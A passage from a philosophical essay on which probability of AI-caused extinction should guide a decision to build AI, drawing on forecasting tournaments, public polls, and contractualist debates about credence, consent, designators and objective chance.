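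After three rounds, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially from risks without historical precedent, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

### How well the forecasters have done

When the institute checked the tournament's short-run forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

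The superforecasters did better than the experts on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the experts were further off on both. Across all resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

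Later forecasts have varied in accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. In a separate survey, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

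In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the short-run results give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The fact that a forecaster underestimated AI's progress therefore doesn't show that they also underestimated its danger, even though the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

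A good record on short-term questions may also come from a habit of predicting no change. The rule that predicted no change did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. People who usually predict no change will build excellent records in ordinary years, but they will be badly wrong about the first event of a new kind. The worried experts aren't necessarily right, though, since they have no record of predicting such events either.

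### Who counts as an expert

Saeri and colleagues accepted people with at least two years in a relevant job, such as research on AI or its governance, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Some participants volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried, especially about the risks they work on. The AI Impacts and Field surveys may have a similar bias, because most of the people invited did not respond. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants came through referrals from staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

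A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares AI risk with the philosophy of religion. Most specialists in that field are theists, but this doesn't show that most philosophers are, because people who already believe in God are more likely to find the subject worth a career.

An invented example shows how much this kind of selection could matter. Suppose that half of all well-informed people put the probability of extinction at 1% and the other half at 25%, and that the worried half are four times as likely to become specialists. The average would be 13% among everyone but 20.2% among specialists. Building would gain the person in the running example 3.5 years at 13% and lose her a little time at 20.2%. But if specialists became worried because of what they learned on the job, correcting for selection would discard their expertise.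 Surveying people before and after they enter the field would help separate the two explanations.

Combining many estimates is also less useful if the experts make the same mistakes. If n people's errors each have a correlation of ρ with everyone else's, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, 272 experts are worth about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten.

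Nobody has measured this correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe, but it is unlikely to be small. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI, so combining their forecasts could not have removed that error. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, which was one of the aims of the Delphi study, but it can also spread one persuasive person's mistake to everyone else.

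### Someone who rejects the pooled figure

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* is a review of the results by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose own estimate for AI extinction was 33%. At that probability, the person in the running example would lose 6.5 years from building. Suppose she agrees with Alexander, but the company tells her she would gain 8.5 years because the tournament's median expert said 3%.

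She has some reason to reconsider. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, discusses the proposal that people should allow for their own fallibility and adjust their probabilities when others disagree. Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't disagree at all if they start from the same probabilities and their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge. But real people may start from different probabilities, which Pettigrew thinks can be rational, and they often can't tell whether others are reporting their honest views.

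A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration goes further. He thinks a long argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. But the sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the other side, and the tournament provides no evidence that good short-run forecasters are better judges of this risk.

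Someone with no view of her own can be justified in relying on expert agreement. A patient may reasonably accept that a drug is safe because most specialists say so, since they have seen its effects on thousands of other patients. Specialists in AI risk have no such record, and they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Someone who has studied the arguments and estimated that probability at 33% is also owed a response to those arguments. The number of people who disagree with her may be evidence that she has made a mistake, but she can't learn from it what the mistake is.

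There may be nobody who can defend the pooled figure. In the example with three estimates, nobody believes 7.2% or 31.7%, so nobody can explain why either would be the right probability. One person does believe the median, but the other two reject her reasons. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI. If so, a single probability may be the wrong tool however people compute it.

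An optimist can make the same complaint. If the company used the arithmetic mean and therefore didn't build, someone convinced that the risk was 0.1% would think she had lost almost ten good years. She wouldn't learn why she was wrong from hearing that the average was 31.7%.

A defender of pooling could reply that people can accept the use of a figure they don't believe. Both sides in a lawsuit can have reason to accept a judge's ruling, although the loser thinks it mistaken. People who can't agree on the probability might likewise accept a principle requiring developers to use an independent panel's estimate, because the alternative is to let each developer use its own. This seems the most promising defence, since Scanlon's test is about principles, but it justifies the procedure without showing that the number is right. A person at risk could still reasonably reject the procedure if one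 side's friends chose the panel, or if the developer chose the formula for combining the estimates after seeing them.

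## The beliefs of the people exposed to the risk

A company could use each person's own estimate of the risk to calculate her prospect, rather than telling her that the estimate is mistaken. Building AI could then be bad for someone who puts the probability of extinction at 33% and good for a neighbour with the same stakes who puts it at 5%. The argument for this is that a contractualist owes each person a separate justification, and someone who expects AI to kill her will not accept that she stands to gain from building it.

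### Consent and the ex ante Pareto principle

People normally rely on their own estimates when deciding whether to take risks to themselves. A climber judges whether the ice will hold, and a patient decides whether an operation is worth its dangers. If everyone at risk from a project would agree to it based on their own estimate of the risk, it is hard to see who could object.

The Pareto principle in economics holds that society should respect any preference that all its members share. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish an ex ante version, which concerns people's preferences before they know the outcome, from an ex post version, which concerns their preferences afterwards. If every person expects to do better under one option, by her own probabilities and values, the ex ante version favours that option. Ex ante contractualism also favours it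 if it uses people's own probabilities, since nobody can complain about her prospect when every alternative would give her a worse one.

Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 has this form, but it doesn't show whose beliefs count when people disagree. Someone who cared only about one child would decide based on the evidence about the vaccine, even if the child was convinced that injections are deadly.

Consent doesn't support using whatever people believe about the risk. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation because she thinks it has a 1% chance of killing her, while the surgeon knows that the figure is 30%. Her consent doesn't justify the operation, and the surgeon has to tell her the correct figure and ask again before he operates.

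### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) objects that people can share a preference for reasons that contradict each other, which he calls spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to a rich, modernised neighbour. Some of its citizens want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love the old way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin thinks an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give their agreement no weight. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a shorter example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

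A case with numbers shows how bad such an agreement can be. Under some project, Ana gains 10 in state S and loses 20 in state T, while Ben loses 20 in S and gains 10 in T. Each gives a probability of 90% to the state that is good for her or him. Each therefore expects

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7

and both want the project. But if they used the same probability q for state S, Ana would expect 30q − 20 and Ben 10 − 30q. She gains only if q is above two thirds, and he gains only if it is below one third.

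| Shared probability of S | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7 | −17 |
| 70% | +1 | −11 |
| 50% | −5 | −5 |
| 10% | −17 | +7 |

Whenever Ana or Ben gains, the other loses 10 more than the gain, so the project fails the contractualist test at every probability they could share. It passes only if the company tells Ana that S is 90% probable and tells Ben that T is 90% probable. These statements can't both be true, so at least one of the company's justifications is unsound.

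Mongin shows that in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, infinitely many such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank at least two consequences in opposite orders. An AI project could easily produce one. An investor may support it because she expects AI to replace most workers and make her rich, while an employee may support it because he expects AI to make his job easier and never replace him.

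Extinction is different, because nearly everyone loses from it. If two people both have the stakes of the person in the running example and both put p below 20%, any average of their estimates is also below 20%, and building is good for both. The problem returns when their stakes differ. Suppose she puts p at 15%, and the younger person from the first section, who has 1 year to gain and 60 to lose, puts it at 1%. By their own estimates, building is worth 2.5 years to her and about 0.4 to him. But if her estimate is right, he can expect to lose about 8 years, and his complaint easily outweighs hers.

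### Why coherence conflicts with unanimity

The ex ante Pareto principle also faces a formal problem, which starts from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities and ranks risky options by expected utility, and that a "social observer", who ranks the options for society, does the same. He proved that if the observer also obeys the Pareto principle, her valuation of an option must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

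The theorem fails when people have their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato state the result for two people, A and B, who agree about at least one pair of options. Both people and the observer satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which let us infer a person's probabilities from her preferences. If the observer also obeys the Pareto principle, A and B can differ in their probabilities or in their utilities, but not in both.

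The reason is easiest to see with two possible states. The observer has one probability for each state, p₁ and p₂, and one utility for what the option brings about in each, Z₁ and Z₂. She therefore values the option at

p₁Z₁ + p₂Z₂

The Pareto principle requires the same number, apart from a constant, to be a weighted sum of the option's value to A, whose probabilities are q₁ and q₂, and its value to B, whose probabilities are r₁ and r₂:

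a(q₁A₁ + q₂A₂) + b(r₁B₁ + r₂B₂)

The two expressions must match for every possible option. They can match if A and B have the same probabilities, which gives Harsanyi's theorem again. They can also match if A and B have the same utilities, in which case the observer's probabilities are an average of theirs, as in arithmetic pooling. If A and B share neither, the expressions match only if the observer gives one of them no weight, which makes the other a dictator.

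In Ana and Ben's case, an observer who counts their gains and losses equally values the project at −10 in both states. She must therefore reject it whatever probabilities she uses, even though the Pareto principle requires her to accept it.

According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the observer coherent and dropping the principle. A contractualist might say the theorem doesn't apply to her, because she compares individual complaints and never values an option for society as a whole. Spurious unanimity is harder for her to dismiss, because it is about people's reasons, and Scanlon's theory rests more on reasons than on agreement.

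### Narrower versions of the principle

Several economists have tried to keep the Pareto principle for the cases where it seems right. Mongin considers a version in which the observer must follow a shared preference only if people also agree in how they rank the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This version doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, who disagree about both, and it removes the formal conflict. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply the principle only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Neither version helps much with AI catastrophe, because people rarely agree on its probability.

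Two later proposals tolerate some disagreement. *No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler 2014) requires that everyone prefer the option and that there be at least one probability which, if they all held it, would make the option better for all of them. Ana and Ben's project fails this test. Building passes it for the older and younger person above, since both would gain at any shared p below about 1.6%. But a probability that nobody has reason to believe could satisfy the condition, so passing the test doesn't justify building. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong 2014) is stricter. It evaluates an outcome under every weighted average of people's beliefs and draws a conclusion only if that conclusion holds under all of them. For the same two people, the averages run from 1% to 15% and the conclusion about building changes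 at about 9.9%, so this criterion gives no answer.

Mongin thinks that an observer may not have to adopt a probability even when everyone agrees on it, because people may hold different pieces of evidence. His example uses balls drawn from an urn, but the same problem can arise in an invented AI case. Suppose that extinction follows only if two independent safeguards both fail, and that each has a 10% chance of failing. Two people with the usual stakes each inspect a different safeguard and find it broken. Each then puts the probability of extinction at 10% and expects to gain 5 years from building. Anyone who heard both reports would know that building will kill both people.

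In Mongin's urn example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's judgement and reconsider. It would also disappear here if each knew that the other had inspected the second safeguard. Using people's own beliefs is therefore more defensible after they have shared what they know.

### What the public believes about AI

Surveys of the public seem to provide the beliefs the proposal needs. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, adds these together as the 63% who say AI "could destroy humanity one day".

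In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults in Australia, in which 25% believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years.

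None of these answers gives a value of p. One respondent might use "moderate" for a 5% risk and another for a 30% risk, a difference large enough to turn a gain into a loss. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully tell Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people, without prompting, to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, but this shows who thinks of AI, not how probable they think extinction from AI is.

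Some people may not have a settled probability. In an older YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but larger shares were concerned about several specific causes of it, including AI. These answers are incoherent if concern tracks probability, because extinction by AI can't be more probable than extinction from any cause. On the natural reading of "likely", the 27% should expect to lose at least 15 years from building, but only 6% of respondents in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Either most of the 27% don't hold the belief very firmly or they see no way for politics to help.

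Questions about acceptable risk are more useful, because they state the probability. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half of them would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the catastrophe would kill a respondent who has 40 years left, the bargain is worth

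0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 40 = 19.4 years

to her, before counting any benefit to the climate. Those who refused may have doubted the 1%, cared about other people and future generations, or objected to gambling with everyone's lives at any odds. Replacing the company's probability with theirs would capture only the first of these.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. For the person in the running example, waiting is better than building now if she keeps at least 7.7 of her 10 good years. A person too old to live through the delay would keep none of them.

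Americans also seem to prefer caution to prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. They preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%, but 63% preferred a ban to no regulation.

### What a frightened person is owed

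If each person's own probability fixes her prospect, the size of these percentages hardly matters, because a contractualist compares complaints one at a time. In the running example, nobody can complain of losing more than 10 years if the company doesn't build, and only someone certain that AI is safe can complain of losing all 10. A person who puts p above 40% expects to lose more than 10 years if the company does build. One such person is enough to make building impermissible, however good or bad her reasons for that estimate, and the 17% in the Politico poll presumably include many.

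The most frightened person would have the same power over much safer projects. In 2008, two men sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. Someone with 40 years to live who thought this had a 1% chance of happening would expect to lose nearly five months of life, which is more than most people could expect to gain from the collider. The proposal can also be too permissive. A company could remove people's complaints by persuading them through advertisements that the risk was tiny, without making its system any safer.

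A defender could count only beliefs that fit the evidence, but then the evidence would determine people's prospects, just as it would if the developer's credence counted only when it fit the evidence. Another proposal is to ask what people would accept if they knew all the facts, but that no longer uses their actual beliefs.

People's own estimates still matter to some extent. A surgeon must respect a competent adult's refusal even if the patient's fear of the operation is exaggerated. But that refusal mainly affects the patient, whereas stopping an AI project also denies its benefits to people who want them. Since people can't each have their way, voting is the better comparison. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, criticises the Pareto principle as an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He thinks we should link preferences to what should come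 about, as democracy does, or link each person's good to the general good. On this view, the polls are relevant to who should decide about AI and what they should decide, even though they can't show whether building it would be good for anyone.

If fear of AI makes someone's life worse, a calculation of her welfare should also include that effect, whether or not AI ever harms anybody. The effect is usually small compared with losing 40 years of life, and a company can sometimes reduce it by explaining what it is doing.

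An explanation is also her most plausible demand, even if her fear exceeds the evidence. The company may not be the right one to give it, because 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders. But 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

If the company can give a person exposed to the risk a good explanation of why her estimate is mistaken, she can't block the project just by remaining afraid, because under Scanlon's formula her objection must be *reasonable*. But if the evidence permits her estimate as well as the company's, she has made no mistake for the company to explain.

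## Objective chance and how the person at risk is described

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of every event, a person's prospect could still depend on how the company describes her. Mahtani (2017) set out this puzzle in *The ex ante pareto principle*. One way to solve it is to replace credences with objective chances, the last of the five candidates for p.

### One patient, two prospects

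A later paper by Mahtani, *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, describes a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. Both have an acute illness, and Penelope has a single dose of the medicine that cures it. Her receptionist says that Ms Smith is in the foyer and Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but she thinks Alice and Belinda are equally likely to be Ms Smith. She can give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive or split it between them. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0.

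| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The table has four columns for two patients, so Ms Jones is either Alice or Belinda. If the full dose goes to the first arrival, Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of getting it, which improves both their prospects. But Ms Jones is certain to get nothing under that policy and would do better with half a dose.

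The puzzle comes from an observation by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were Venus, but a Greek who didn't know that could believe things about Hesperus that she didn't believe about Phosphorus. Similarly, Penelope can be sure that Ms Smith will get the dose and unsure whether Alice will, even if Alice is Ms Smith.

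In this example, the strongest complaint is against splitting the dose under both descriptions, so a contractualist who compares complaints gets the same answer either way. Alice and Belinda each have a complaint of 1 against splitting it. Under the other description, Ms Smith has a complaint of 6 against splitting it, and Ms Jones has a complaint of 4 against not splitting it. With two people the answer is always the same, because redescribing them doesn't change the sum of their prospects, but with more people the description can change the verdict.

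Mahtani calls a set of designators admissible if each person has exactly one designator in the set and the decision-maker knows this. She proposes that a policy is better for everyone beforehand only if, under every admissible set, it improves at least one person's prospect and worsens nobody's. Neither of Penelope's policies meets this condition.

The test would be much too easy to pass if it required only one admissible set of descriptions. Mahtani imagines that a coin has rolled under a sofa and nobody knows how it landed. "The F" is Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "the F*" is the other person. Suppose that Chris is the older person from the first section, Dom is the younger one, and the probability of extinction is 5%. Building is worth 7.5 years to Chris and −2.05 years to Dom, but about 2.7 years to both the F and the F*. A company could therefore remove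 Dom's loss from the assessment by tossing a coin and not looking at it. Mahtani shows that, in nearly all cases, requiring only one set would favour whichever policy had the greater total welfare, which is the kind of reasoning contractualism is meant to avoid.

Mahtani argues against banning strange designators like "the F". She points out that the F is a real person, and that someone who had looked under the sofa could tell the decision-maker a great deal about him. The decision-maker might then know the F better than she knows Chris. In any case, concern for each person's prospect shouldn't depend on how much the decision-maker knows about him.

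Mahtani's own rule may be too demanding. In one of her examples, a risky policy raises Martha's prospect from 4 to 4.5 and leaves Neil with 15 whatever happens. But someone designated as Neil if the gamble succeeds and Martha if it fails has a prospect of 7.5 under the risky policy and 9.5 under the safe one. The risky policy therefore fails her rule, even though it seems a harmless improvement. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) also objects to her solution. In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani gives policymakers more modest advice. She suggests that they ask how else they could designate the people affected, and whether that would change their decision.

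### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give another reason not to rely on prospects that look good for every named person. Two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The second leaves one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each.

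Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve nevertheless think Teresa should choose the first medicine. They assume that she rightly cares about the worse off, and that if she knew which child would be severely impaired, she would not impose this on him to give the other perfect sight. Since she knows she would make the same choice whichever child it was, they conclude that she should make it now. Someone acting only for Adam might prefer the second medicine, and so might someone acting only for Bill, but one of them would change his mind if he knew which child would be severely impaired.

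The argument depends on what Teresa would choose if she knew the facts. A contractualist who measured complaints only by how much each person loses would choose the second medicine even then, because one child would gain 0.2 from it and the other would lose 0.15. To agree with Teresa, the contractualist would have to give extra weight to the complaint of the child who ends up worse off.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also consider the view that an unequal result is less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. On that view, the second medicine might be the better choice after all. They add that an objective chance may reduce the unfairness more than a probability that only reflects someone's ignorance.

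### Dust, Wheel and Gas

Steuwer bases a whole version of contractualism on that difference. He argues for it with a series of imaginary disasters, several of which he takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government has more than one way to prevent the catastrophe. One option will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The alternative endangers the 40 million people of California:

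- In Dust, the alternative kills exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- In Wheel, it puts all Californians under a giant roulette wheel, which picks one of them by a truly random process and kills that person.
- In Gas, there is a chance of 1 in 40 million that a gas turns toxic and kills every Californian.

In all three cases, any Californian the government can name has a 1 in 40 million probability of dying. If she has 40 years left to live, her expected loss is about half a minute of life. An ex ante contractualist who uses credences would therefore save Bob's leg in each case.

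Steuwer would save it in Wheel and Gas but not in Dust. In Dust, one living person already has the predisposition, and her chance of dying is 1 whether or not anyone knows her name. "The Californian with the predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does, and she has a full complaint against being killed. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the wheel will kill" doesn't refer to anyone until the wheel spins. Before then, each Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, and nobody has a complaint as strong as Bob's.

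Steuwer calls his view objective ex ante contractualism. It discounts a complaint only by the objective chance that the harm will happen. This answers the objection in the first section about a vaccine that kills ten people with a certain gene. Those ten have full complaints even if nobody knows who they are. But a vaccine that also killed ten people, through random mutations, might be permissible. Steuwer accepts this consequence.

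Using objective chance also removes the contradiction in Penelope's case. If Alice is Ms Smith, her chance of getting the dose under the first policy is 1, whichever name is used. The two descriptions gave her different prospects only because Penelope didn't know whether Alice was Ms Smith.

Mahtani raises a difficulty for solutions of this kind. Someone who doesn't know that "George Orwell" was Eric Blair's pen name has to allow that Orwell and Blair might have been two people, so the two names don't pick out the same person in every possibility she considers. Steuwer avoids the problem by considering only possibilities that share the actual past, so Orwell is Blair in all of them. But the decision-maker may not know enough about the past to tell who has which chance. In Dust, she can't say whether Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara has a chance of death of 0 or 1. She can still make the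 decision, because she knows that exactly one Californian has a chance of 1.

### The luckless and the doomed

Frick disagrees with Steuwer about Dust. As Steuwer reports Frick's view, it matters morally whether the victim can be identified. If the government can't find out who has the predisposition, or could do so only at an excessive cost, Frick thinks it should treat the case as one in which 40 million people each have a very weak complaint.

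Steuwer replies that contractualism is about what would be justifiable to people, and nobody has to deliver the justification in person. He imagines the president apologising to the victim. She might address Charlotte Williams by name, or address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" without knowing who that is. Both apologies address one particular person, and Steuwer thinks the name adds nothing of moral importance. But an apology given before the wheel spins, to whichever Californian it will kill, has no particular person to address.

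Thinking of people by name can even hide a conflict between their interests. Steuwer describes a doctor who has to give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease *x* and the other has disease *y*, but she doesn't know who has which. If she thinks of them by name, both seem to have the same interests, because each is equally likely to have either disease. But she knows that any treatment that favours the patient with *x* will be worse for the patient with *y*.

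Steuwer's other argument is about fairness. After a fair lottery, the organisers can tell a loser that she might have won, but they can't say this to someone who was bound to lose from the start. He calls people who had a real chance of avoiding harm "luckless" and people who didn't "doomed", and thinks the doomed have the stronger complaint.

He illustrates this with a story that Anatol Rapoport told about an air base in the Second World War, though Rapoport could not vouch for its truth. Only one in four planes survived their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would stay behind and the other half would carry extra bombs and too little fuel to return. This would have cut the death rate from 75% to 50%, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer changes the story so that all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes carry the extra bombs. He finds this plan no less objectionable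 than the original plan, although, given what anyone knows, it offers every pilot better odds than the usual missions.

That judgement is open to doubt. A pilot who wanted to live would have reason to prefer a 50% chance of death to a 75% chance, even if someone had already loaded the planes. The philosopher Nir Eyal suggests the plan troubles people because the commanders would be killing their own pilots. Steuwer answers that he would feel the same if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders could still call the planes back. But commanders who could find out which planes lacked fuel ought to do so, and that could explain some of the discomfort.

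### Chance in a deterministic world

Steuwer's view requires objective chances between 0 and 1. If the past and the laws of physics determine everything, they fixed who the victim would be long before the wheel spun, and Wheel is no different from Dust.

Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which someone describes the world. Statistical mechanics uses probabilities to explain why ice melts in water, and he argues that they can't just measure human ignorance, because ignorance doesn't explain why ice melts. A process can be fully determined at the level of particles and still be open at the level of agents and everyday objects. In his example, a coin might land heads if flipped with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is slightly greater. But nobody can choose a force that precisely. People only have the option of flipping the coin, and the chance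 of heads given that option is one half. Contractualism assesses the options people have, so Steuwer thinks it should use the chances attached to those options.

On this account, some probabilities are only credences, not chances. If someone flips the coin and covers it with her hand, it has already landed, and one half is only her credence about how. A lottery won by whoever has the earliest birthday in the year also involves no chance, even if nobody knows anyone's birthday.

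### Whether anyone is there

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that a different distinction matters more, at least for ex post contractualists. In one example, someone must either fire a revolver at a person or destroy an opaque box. The revolver has one bullet in its six chambers, and the cylinder has already been spun. The probability that somebody is inside the box is 1 in 6. Either choice therefore has a 1 in 6 probability of killing one person.

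Zameska would destroy the box. In Zameska's terms, a standpoint is a position from which somebody might object, and it is definite if we are certain that a real person occupies it. The person in front of the gun has a definite standpoint, while a person in the box has an indefinite one because the box may be empty. If it is empty, anyone who fires the gun has endangered a real person without protecting anyone, and can't justify that to the person they endangered.

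The distinction between chance and credence does not separate the two options. By the time of the choice, the bullet is already in its chamber and the box is either full or empty. Before the cylinder spun and before someone decided whether to fill the box, both outcomes may have been matters of chance. Whether the risk is a matter of chance or credence therefore depends on the moment considered, and at any comparable moment it is the same for both options. Zameska adds that a truly random trigger would make the gun's possible victim luckless rather than doomed, but the standpoint would still be definite.

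If the box held either 100 people or nobody, Zameska's rule would still seem to favour destroying it, which is an unattractive consequence. Zameska replies that contractualists already have trouble whenever they refuse to add up many people's complaints, but acknowledges that a critic could use the example against contractualism itself.

### Everyone, or a vulnerable tenth

If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, describing a person differently can't change her probability of dying. Charlotte Williams dies if and only if the tallest person in California does. If the people at risk also have the same stakes, every designator yields the same prospect, and Mahtani's rule gives the same verdict as a rule that uses names. The people who would die also have definite standpoints, at least if the catastrophe comes soon. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes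 are perfectly correlated. Teresa would build the AI system if she knew it was safe and wouldn't if she knew it was deadly, so without knowing which it is, she can't infer what she would do with full information.

How a person is described matters much more if only some people die. Suppose a system is certain to cause a disaster that kills the one person in ten who has some hidden biological vulnerability. With the usual stakes, each survivor gains 10 years and each victim loses 40. If nobody knows whether a named person is vulnerable, building the system is worth an expected 5 years to her. But it is worth −40 years to "the oldest vulnerable person", because she is certain to die. A named person's probability of death would also be 10% if the disaster killed one person in ten chosen by a truly random process, or if it had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

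| Disaster | Probability that a named person dies | Highest chance of death that anyone already faces | Steuwer's verdict on building |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable tenth die | 10% | 100% | Forbidden |
| A random tenth die | 10% | 10% | Permitted |
| A 10% chance that everyone dies | 10% | 10% | Permitted |

On Steuwer's view, building is wrong in the first case because a vulnerable person would lose 40 years if the company built, while nobody would lose more than 10 if it didn't. On Frick's view, the company may build if it can't identify the vulnerable people, because each named person would gain 5 years. Mahtani's rule doesn't count building as an improvement for everyone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would probably reject building, since full information would always reveal some people who lose 40 years so that others can gain 10.

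Steuwer seems to be right about this case. The company knows it would be killing one person in ten. It can truthfully tell each named person that she will probably gain, but only because nobody has found out who the victims are. The dispute would matter less if a cheap test for the vulnerability existed, because Frick's exception covers only victims who would be impossible or too costly to identify.

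The vulnerable people's complaint is weaker if the disaster might not happen. If its chance is *q*, a vulnerable person gains from building when *q* is below the usual break-even point of 20%. Her complaint against building is stronger than the others' complaint against not building only when *q* is above 40%. By contrast, building improves every named person's prospect even if the disaster is certain.

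We may not know whether the vulnerability exists. In that case, Mahtani would not admit "the oldest vulnerable person" as a designator, because it may not pick out anyone, and Zameska would consider the standpoint indefinite. Zameska tentatively suggests discounting the reasons attached to such a standpoint by the probability that somebody occupies it. If there were a 10% probability that anyone is vulnerable, a complaint of 40 years would count as 4 years.

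### A finished system

Suppose that a company has finished training a system and must decide whether to release it. Assume for simplicity that the system's parameters, the numbers set by training, already determine whether releasing it will cause human extinction. The chance of extinction is then either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. The company's credence that release would cause extinction is 10%.

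On objective chance alone, release is worth either 10 years or −40 years to the person in the running example. The company can't act on that without knowing which figure is correct. It can calculate the expected chance by weighting each possible chance by its credence:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10%

If the expected chance is 10%, release is worth 5 years to her. But that 10% comes from the company's credence in the deadly case. A critic whose credence is 40% would calculate an expected chance of 40% and a loss of 10 years, so appealing to objective chance does not settle whose credence to use.

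The philosopher David Lewis connected the two kinds of probability in what he called the Principal Principle. If someone knows that the chance of an event is *x*, and has no further information about whether it will happen, her credence should also be *x*. If she doesn't know the chance, her credence should be an average of the possible chances:

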